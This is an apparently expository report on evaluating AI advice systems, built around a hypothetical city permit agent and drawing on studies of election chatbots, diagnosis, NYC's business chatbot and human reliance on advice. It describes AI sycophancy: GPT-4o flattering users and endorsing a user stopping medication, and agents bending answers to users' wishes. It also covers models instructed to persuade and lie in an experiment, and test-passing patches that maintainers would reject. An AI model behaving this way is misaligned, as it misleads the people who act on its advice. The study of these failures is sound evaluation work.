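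For questions within its job, the agent can use its own confidence to decide whether to answer. The city sets a threshold, and the agent passes a question to a clerk when its confidence is below that threshold. A higher threshold reduces coverage, which is the share of questions the agent answers, and usually reduces the error rate too.

Suppose the city tests the agent on 1,000 questions about sheds and fences. A wrong answer costs a resident $120 on average, and a referral costs $15 in the clerk's and resident's time. Suppose also that the clerks make no mistakes.

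| Lowest confidence at which the agent answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Correct answers withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 120 | 12.0% | 0 | $14,400 |
| 50% | 92% | 76 | 8.3% | 36 | $10,320 |
| 70% | 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 120 | $7,800 |
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 2.0% | 390 | $8,700 |

The 70% threshold costs the least. Raising it to 90% would prevent 30 more wrong answers, but clerks would have to handle another 300 questions, 270 of which the agent would have answered correctly.

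The general rule is to refer a question when

chance of a wrong answer × harm of a wrong answer > cost of a referral

Here the agent should refer a question if its chance of being wrong is above 15/120, or 12.5%. If a wrong answer cost $4,000, as it might with structural work, the threshold would be below 0.4%. Even the agent's most confident answers are wrong 2% of the time, so clerks should take all such questions. The threshold should therefore vary by subject.

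A threshold works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and some accurate agents are almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The city should also measure the final error rate on new questions, because a threshold may suit the questions used to choose it partly by luck.

### Advice about voting

Evaluations need to count errors and harms separately, because some false statements are harmless and a true answer can leave out something the user needs, such as a voting deadline. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, reported both when it asked five chatbots about voting with a disability. More than a third of the answers contained false information, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting.

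Combining several faults into one failure rate also makes the harm harder to judge. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that the company Forum AI published in May 2026. The chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers therefore failed only for bias or poor sources, which are real faults but less likely to send a voter to the wrong place. The 36% figure would also count a wrong registration deadline the same as a wrong date in a candidate's biography.

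States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms. States United found that their accuracy had improved, but their answers to common questions were still incomplete and inconsistent, and they directed voters to the state's official election website less than half the time. Election rules differ between states and even precincts, and change with each election. A voter who gets an answer for the wrong state or year could miss a deadline, and a link to the official site would offer a chance to notice the mistake.

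Testers also have to use the product that the public uses. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), the AI Democracy Projects had more than 40 election officials and AI experts rate five models' answers to voters' questions. CBS News reported that Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't closely match how people use chatbots. Meta also pointed out that Llama 2, its model in the test, is meant for developers. The company said that when it put the same questions to its public chatbot, Meta AI, most of the replies directed users to authoritative information.

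The objection is partly fair, because a harness can add a search tool or an instruction to refer voters to officials. But a company's own repeat of the test is weaker evidence than a repeat graded by the original experts. The city can avoid the dispute by testing its permit agent through the public website, with the same instructions and tools the agent will have when residents use it.

It should also test every language in which it offers the service, because the permit agent could give sound advice in English but leave out an exception in Spanish. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, checks election answers for gaps between languages as well as problems with accuracy and sources.

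### Diagnosis with simulated patients

Medical diagnosis is one of the few kinds of advice that researchers can often check against a trustworthy answer, because the patient's doctors eventually established what was wrong. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second group of cases that an emergency department would see more often.

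| Who made the diagnosis | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | |
| Physicians without references | 22% | |
| Physicians in the emergency comparison | | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the benchmark. The system or physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. This test resembles giving advice much more than a multiple-choice exam does, because the adviser has to decide what it needs to know.

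At first, the Gatekeeper returned "Not Available" when somebody ordered a test that wasn't in the published case. This showed which tests the original doctors had considered worthwhile. The researchers changed it to generate a synthetic result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none revealed the diagnosis.

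The grading follows the same principle as NYU's question. A model judge scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5 using criteria written by physicians. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, which means the patient's care would stay largely the same despite any small error. A score of 3 means the error would change the tests or the expected course of the illness, and a score of 1 means following the diagnosis would probably lead to harmful care. When physicians graded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge's pass-or-fail verdict on five, and in four of those the judge was too strict.

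A single accuracy figure omits much of this information. Two systems could each be right in 83% of cases, but one might score mostly 3s on the rest and the other mostly 1s. A hospital would want to know which it was getting, so the evaluator should report how many diagnoses received each score.

The benchmark also estimates the cost of every test ordered, which stops a system from improving its accuracy by ordering every test. In the *Science* study, a version of MAI-DxO designed to save money was right in 81% of the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. The permit agent needs a similar check, because it could avoid missing any necessary permits by recommending every permit.

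The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO can choose useful questions and tests and reach the right diagnosis from accurate replies. It is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a hospital. The Gatekeeper answers clearly and in clinical language, while a real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it. Microsoft compared the system with physicians working alone, although difficult cases often go to specialists. Nobody received treatment, so the results can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner.

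The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists studies in which AI matched or outperformed clinicians on selected reasoning tasks. It warns that most of these studies used simulated cases and don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Testing with real patients will give a much better idea of how the system handles incomplete answers. But comparing assessments won't show whether following the system's advice makes patients healthier.

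### New York City's business chatbot

In the fall of 2023, New York City released a chatbot to help business owners check the city's rules. Reporters at The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, found that some of its advice would have led owners to break the law. It told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026) and landlords that they could discriminate by source of income (TechRadar, *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*).

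Wilkins adds in *Fight City Hall* that the chatbot said a store could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless stores in 2020. In its answer about tips, the chatbot presented information about the rule and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. A grader that checked only whether the information matched its source could have missed the error.

The city kept the chatbot online after the reports. Mayor Eric Adams said staff had been told to fix the problems, and the city changed the notice on the page. In the new notice, the city called the chatbot "a beta product" and told people not to use its responses as legal or professional advice, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). But business owners had little reason to ask about the rules unless they meant to act on the answers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office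 of Technology and Innovation* later faulted the chatbot's accuracy too. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to take it down.

A fairly small test before release could have caught such errors. If a chatbot gives illegal advice on 10% of the questions that owners ask, a test of 30 independent questions has about a 96% chance of revealing at least one case. At 5%, the chance is still 79%.

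The choice of questions would have mattered more than their number. The test would have needed questions about things that owners might want to do but the law forbids, such as keeping tips, and about recent changes in the law, such as the ban on cashless stores. It would also have needed questions about similar things that the law allows, so that a chatbot that always answered "no" would fail. Specialists in labour, housing and consumer law would have had to write the correct answers beforehand and grade both the chatbot's conclusions and its sources.

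The city would also have needed a rule for acting on the results. It could have decided, for example, to delay the release after any advice to break the law until staff had corrected the cause and the chatbot had passed a new set of questions. Until then, the chatbot could have linked to the official rules without interpreting them.

### Advice that bends to the user's wishes

In all three examples, the chatbot told people they could do what they had asked about. It may have misread the rules, or it may have tended to give the answer an owner would like, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Evaluators can't tell which explanation is right from the published examples, but they can use paired prompts to find out.

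Paired prompts work like the paired tests of situatedness, but the tester changes only what the user seems to want, so the correct answer stays the same. One resident might ask the permit agent, "Does a 24-inch deck need a permit?" Another might write, "My contractor says a 24-inch deck doesn't need a permit, and I really can't afford another delay. That's right, isn't it?"

Suppose the city runs 200 such pairs, all about work that needs a permit.

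| Neutral version | Hopeful version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 180 |
| Right | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

The agent is wrong in 4 of the neutral versions (2%) and 18 of the hopeful ones (9%), so the resident's wish adds 7 percentage points to the error rate. An inconsistent agent would also change some answers, but it should do so about equally often in both directions. If inconsistency were the only cause, at least 16 of the 18 changed answers would go from right to wrong in only about 1 in 1,500 tests.

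The city should also include cases where the work needs no permit but the resident hopes to hear that it does, perhaps to stop a neighbour's project. If the agent gives in to both kinds of resident, it is following their wishes. If it makes mistakes only when residents hope to avoid a permit, it may have learned to be lenient.

Another test is to challenge the agent after it has answered. If a resident replies "Are you sure?" without offering new information, the agent should keep a correct answer. It should change the answer if the resident mentions that the deck is actually 12 inches high, a height the rule exempts. The tester should count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, because only the latter make the advice worse.

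Users' ratings are a poor way to detect this fault and can cause it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who reported stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI attributed the change partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers have since reduced the problem, and Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. But a permit agent could acquire the fault again if the city tuned it to please residents, who will often rate a false "no permit needed" higher than a correct answer that they need one.

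## Measuring what happens when people follow the advice

The permit agent's advice helps or harms residents only if they act on it, and good advice won't help a resident who misunderstands it. The city therefore has to observe what people do with the advice.

### Answer, advice, answer again

Psychologists use the judge-adviser design to measure how advice changes people's answers. A person, the judge, answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. Researchers first used the design to study advice between people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants guessed the year of a historical event, such as the signing of the US Constitution, and then received an adviser's estimate.

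When the answers are numbers, the tester can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a resident guesses that a deck permit costs $40, the agent says $60, and the resident settles on $55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75, so the resident moved three-quarters of the way towards the agent's figure. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

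The formula can give extreme weights when the first answer is close to the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked people to estimate how many beans were in a jar. Someone who starts at 600, sees advice of 544 and finishes at 4,480 has a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded weights above 5 or below −5, and a tester should set a rule like this in advance. Averages can also mislead, because the weights in this study tended to cluster near 0 and 1, so few people might have a weight near an average of 0.6.

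The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the advice helped. If the deck permit really costs $45, the resident's first guess was off by $5 and the final one by $10, but the weight is still 0.75.

### When more reliance is worse

Reliance is what people do with advice, and trust is how they feel about the adviser. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because people may follow advice for reasons other than trust, such as saving time.

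| | Person follows the advice | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is better than the person's answer | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is no better | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Suppose 100 residents disagree with the agent about whether their projects need a permit. The agent is right in 60 cases and the resident in the other 40. Two groups of residents might respond as follows.

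| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | All advice followed | Residents who end up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 90 | 58 |
| Group B | 48 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 58 | 78 |

Group A relies on the agent much more and does much worse. A city that measured success by how often residents took the agent's advice would prefer Group A's results.

Bo and colleagues combine the two kinds of reliance in a ratio:

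appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

Group A's ratio is 0.90 / 0.90, or 1, which means its members follow good and bad advice equally often. Group B's is 0.80 / 0.25, or 3.2. But a high ratio can hide a lot of underreliance. People who follow 4% of good advice and 1% of bad advice have a ratio of 4, although they reject almost all the good advice. The city should therefore report both shares along with the ratio.

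These measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. They therefore miss the harm an agent can do by agreeing with a mistake. For example, if a resident wrongly believes that a deck needs no permit and a sycophantic agent agrees, the resident may start building with more confidence.

### People alone, the agent alone, and both together

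Requiring people to answer a question before they see advice makes them think about the question, which can change how they treat the advice. Bo and colleagues expect many users to skip this step in ordinary use, and a resident who asks the permit agent about a deck may have no first answer. To find out whether the agent helps such residents, the city has to compare people who have the agent with similar people who don't.

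Suppose the city recruits residents who are planning building work and randomly gives half of them the agent as well as the website. The others get only the website. The city also gives the agent the complete facts of each case and grades its answers. Specialists decide which permits each project needs.

| Who decides | Right permits chosen |
|---|---|
| Residents with the website only | 70% |
| Agent alone, with all the facts | 95% |
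| Residents with the agent | 75% |

The decision to release the agent depends mainly on the difference between 70% and 75%. The 95% helps explain that difference. The agent usually gives the right answer when it has all the facts, so most failures probably come from what residents tell it or what they do with its reply. A better set of questions might therefore help more than a more accurate model.

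Random assignment matters because residents who choose to use an agent may have simpler projects or more experience with city websites. Without it, evaluators could credit the agent for better results that those advantages produced.

The trial also has to be large enough to detect the gain. With 300 residents in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gain would run from about −2 to 12 points, so the agent might not have helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 70% to 75%, the city would need about 1,250 residents in each group. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% with the same probability would require only about 290 in each group.

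### The Oxford medical trial

Researchers led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford made this comparison for medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Nearly 1,300 members of the public had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use a language model, while a control group relied on other sources, such as online searches or their own judgment.

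*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when working alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These people did no better than the control group at identifying the condition or choosing what to do. A hospital that had tested only the models would have expected a large benefit that patients didn't get.

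The Oxford researchers found three kinds of problem:

- People often didn't know which facts the model needed.
- Small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers.
- Replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, and people had trouble telling them apart.

A permit agent could have the same problems. A resident might not mention that a garage is attached to the house because it doesn't seem important, or might not be able to tell which of five recommendations matters. The city could have the agent ask for missing facts, but that wouldn't help with the second problem.

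*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the first difficulty the "preformulation gap". A benchmark case already contains the relevant facts in a usable form, whereas a doctor has to draw them out of the patient, which is a large part of a doctor's work. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

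The trial's main weakness is that participants were acting out scenarios. Someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, but may be frightened or in pain. The trial also couldn't show whether anyone became healthier. Still, it is strong evidence that a model's score on complete cases poorly predicts how much the model will help the public.

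Newer models may be better at asking questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a much larger study that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom assessment, some with instructions to ask follow-up questions. But the study compares the system's lists of possible diagnoses with those of clinicians. It doesn't test whether users then make better decisions, so it can't show whether the Oxford result still holds.

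### Advice on personal problems

Many questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether to quit a job, have no correct answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) points out that advice on such questions is hard to mark right or wrong, and that the chat record often doesn't show whether the person took it. An evaluator can still check whether people who receive advice end up better off.

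The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied what happens when people follow AI advice, using a representative sample of 2,302 people (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers measured everyone's well-being before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and two to three weeks later.

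At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate for personal problems slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as advice about small matters, and more than 60% reported following the high-stakes advice.

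Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups' well-being was about the same.

The trial also shows why an evaluator shouldn't compare people who followed the advice with people who didn't. Those who followed it improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true for advice about hobbies, so the difference doesn't prove that the advice worked. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The city should therefore compare all the residents it offered the agent with all those it didn't.

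The advice may still have been useful. The control group also talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether discussing a problem with the model is better than talking to a friend or to nobody. A general measure of well-being could also miss a narrower benefit, such as a better job application. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, although these made up only 0.09% of the model's messages. The trial also covered only a single conversation, with a model that is now old.

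The figures for following advice also depend on people's own reports, which can be unreliable. In a separate study of 52 people's chat histories, Cheng, Lam and colleagues found that participants underestimated how often they asked AI for personal judgments and decisions. People also don't follow everything they read. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification, but that reluctance doesn't protect people from bad advice that sounds good.

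### When an assistant keeps getting it wrong

People who use an assistant repeatedly might learn how much to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, and answered each one again.

The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, so the researchers could measure how much influence it still had.

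Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. Both experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with a harder test, in which the model argued against a correct answer that the participant had felt very confident about. The table shows how often the model persuaded participants in the final conversation.

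| Model's first four answers | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident, with feedback | Confident, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

People who got feedback relied much less on a model that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the model's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

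In the second experiment, participants without feedback estimated that the consistently wrong model made more errors than the consistently right one, with average ratings of 4.0 and 3.0 out of 7, but they followed both about equally often. A survey about trust might therefore make people seem careful when their decisions are not.

People also relied on the model from the start. In the fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, participants who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation followed the model's advice 83% of the time and the human advisers' 50% of the time. Participants' reliance mostly started high and fell when they saw mistakes.

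The experiments probably overstate the danger from an honest agent. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie, while a permit agent should admit when it is unsure. Most participants in the first three experiments were young psychology students, and the final answers had no serious consequences for them. But an honest agent that misreads a rule can still defend its mistake fluently.

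Residents rarely learn quickly whether permit advice was right. The city could tell them, for example by writing to them when a clerk discovers that the agent advised them wrongly. It could run a trial to test whether those residents then check the agent's next answer more carefully.

### The side effects of clarifying questions

An agent that asks for the height of a deck can give a better answer than one that guesses, but people may check the answer less carefully after responding to the agent's questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip.

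In one case, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions, including whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. The others got a plan straight away. Each participant saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a plan might let the user install the lock themselves but include a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

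| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

After answering the assistant's questions, people accepted more plans, both sound and faulty, but were no better at telling which were which. They felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check, though their general trust in it didn't change significantly. The effect was strongest for the parts of a plan the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of plans with a fault in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

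Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences. In real use, the questions might also prevent faulty plans, but the researchers kept the number of faulty plans fixed. If people accept 39% of faulty plans without questions and 52% with them, the questions have to cut the share of faulty plans by more than a quarter before people accept fewer of them overall. A drop from 20% to 10% would be enough, but a drop from 20% to 16% would not.

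The city should therefore let its agent ask necessary questions and then test whether residents still notice mistakes in the answers. The agent could also recheck its final advice against the rules, especially the parts it had asked about.

### Warnings and other remedies

Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Bo and colleagues tested a warning and two other remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, an entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the contents of two jars. After each first answer, they saw advice that GPT-4o had generated. The researchers deliberately included as much bad advice as good.

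One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted words the model had generated with less certainty. The fourth group saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer for themselves. The table shows the results for the logic questions.

| Form of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Appropriate reliance ratio |
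|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a warning | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

All three remedies led people to reject more bad advice. Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer also seemed to make people reject more good advice, though those two increases could be due to chance. Only the warning significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions; no remedy improved it on the jar task. With three remedies tested on two tasks, at least one result this strong would appear by chance roughly one time in five, so this is weak evidence that warnings work.

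When the agent is usually right, making people reject more advice, both good and bad, can do more harm than good. If residents respond as these participants did and the agent is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, highlighting would stop about two residents from following bad advice and lead about 13 others to ignore good advice. Residents might behave differently with a more accurate agent, so the city should test a remedy at roughly the error rate it expects in use.

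Participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right before seeing the advice and 46.1% after. They could have reached 62.1% by always choosing the better of their own answer and the advice. Their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice.

Other studies also give little evidence that general warnings work. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people respond to false statements by AI advisers. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. New York City gave a similar warning when it told users that its business chatbot was a beta product.

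Blanchard and colleagues found better evidence for remedies that make an answer easier to check. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Telling people where a system tends to fail also looked promising, and in one study it helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. The permit agent could tell residents that it sometimes misses flood-zone rules and give them a map to check their address.

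They also recommend measuring separately whether people suspect a mistake, whether they check, and whether they change their decision. If residents open the map but still follow the wrong advice, the map may be hard to understand. If they never open it, the city needs to make the warning more noticeable or the check quicker.

### When models change before the study ends

The main objection to all these studies is that they are slow, while developers replace models every few months. Luettgau and colleagues published their results in November 2025, about 18 months after OpenAI released the GPT-4o version they had tested. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 while Jones and colleagues were running their experiments, so the researchers had to use GPT-5 for the fourth experiment.

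Changing the model affected its behavior as well as its accuracy. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up arguing for a false answer, while GPT-5 never did. Results from an older model may therefore poorly predict how often a newer one will persuade people.

One reply is that people change more slowly than models. Jones and colleagues have some evidence for this. In part of their third experiment, participants saw only a one-line hint, with no conversation. With feedback, 25% accepted the final hint if the earlier hints had been right, and 6% did if the earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The need for feedback therefore doesn't seem to depend on how a particular model talks. But everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback, so it couldn't test whether people also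 fail to notice GPT-5's mistakes without feedback.

A deployer can also separate the part of the result that changes quickly from the part that may last:

share of cases in which someone follows wrong advice = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that people follow

Suppose the permit agent gives wrong advice in 5% of cases, and a trial finds that residents follow 60% of that wrong advice. Wrong advice then misleads residents in 3% of cases. If a new version is wrong in only 2% of cases, the city can predict without repeating the whole trial that the figure will fall to 1.2%, assuming residents still follow 60% of the wrong advice. But if the new version's mistakes are more convincing and residents follow 90% of them, the figure will be 1.8%. The city should therefore use a small group of residents to recheck how much of the wrong advice people follow after each major change.

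Human studies don't all have to take long. Half of the participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished within 10 minutes, and half of those in the study of clarifying questions finished within 17. Much of the work goes into writing the cases, recruiting people and analysing the results, but a city can keep its cases and a panel of volunteers for later studies. Simulated users would be faster, but the city would first have to show that they follow bad advice as often as real residents do.

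Some outcomes will always take time to appear, such as trouble over a missing permit when an owner sells a house. For those, the city can measure an earlier step, such as whether the resident applied for the right permit, and follow a smaller group for longer to check whether that step predicts the outcome.

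## Testing in live use and deciding whether to deploy

An agent can do better or worse in live use than its benchmark scores suggest. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes causes of both errors. Developers can train on any task precise enough for a program to grade, and benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work. Both make scores too high. Scores can be too low because an agent that could do the job runs out of budget or is stopped by a website's bot check, which a person could clear in seconds for one run but not for hundreds.

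A single score also hides differences between harnesses and kinds of work. For *AlphaEval* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. Claude Opus 4.6 got the best score, 64.4 out of 100, in the coding tool Claude Code, but only 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so an HR department would learn little from the overall score.

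### Patches that pass the tests

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared automatic grades with human judgments of the same work. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

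Maintainers don't always agree about good work. When METR showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of those patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written.

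The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may differ for current models.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. When METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems, the grader had rejected a valid solution in only one case. But those problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which experts had already screened for such tests, so other benchmarks may understate agents' abilities more.

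Real projects' decisions to accept or reject agents' patches are also hard to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects accepted changes made with Claude Code less often than the same developers' own changes. It also cites evidence that many rejections happen because a reviewer abandons the patch or somebody else has already fixed the problem. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 changes proposed by agents and found that 15.4% of the accepted ones had needed explicit help from a reviewer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes in which acceptance was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

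A city will have the same trouble if it judges its permit agent by how many of the agent's applications the clerks approve. It should also record what the clerks corrected and recheck some approved applications later.

### Developers with and without AI

In separate trials, METR (2026) tested whether AI tools save experienced open-source developers time. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

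| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At the time of the first trial, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, yet developers who used AI took longer.

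METR considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks the real savings are probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long a task took.

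The city could face the same problem if it compared clerks with and without the permit agent, because clerks who like the agent might keep tedious cases out of the trial. To prevent this, a program could assign every incoming case at random before any clerk sees it. The city should also count the cases that clerks leave unfinished.

### Open-world evaluation

An open-world evaluation is a close study of an agent on one or a few long, real tasks. Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to distinguish it from a benchmark.

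| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, with many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | None after the setup | Allowed when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test |
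| Method of evaluation | A combined score | Detailed reading of the logs |

An evaluation doesn't need all five features. Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The agents worked in a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the experiment because it was a single two-week task that people judged by studying the result. It cost about $20,000, which shows why nobody repeats such experiments hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues don't count some real deployments, such as Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, because the main aim was to fix the flaws.

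Live settings can reveal faults that a test designer might not think of. When Claude ran a small shop for Anthropic and the company Andon Labs, customers talked it into giving away stock.

### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the publishing process, since many benchmarks already test programming. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers.

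The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The researchers did two dry runs, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and fixed several faults in the setup.

They also told the agent it was taking part in an evaluation. A capable model might have worked this out anyway, and knowing about the test can't give an agent an ability it lacks. They said they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as bot checks.

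In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four unavoidable interventions resulted from Apple's security rules, the human approval required before release, and a crash of the harness. In the fifth, which was avoidable, the agent lost track of where it had stored its login details and asked for help. After a reminder, it found a stored key and carried on.

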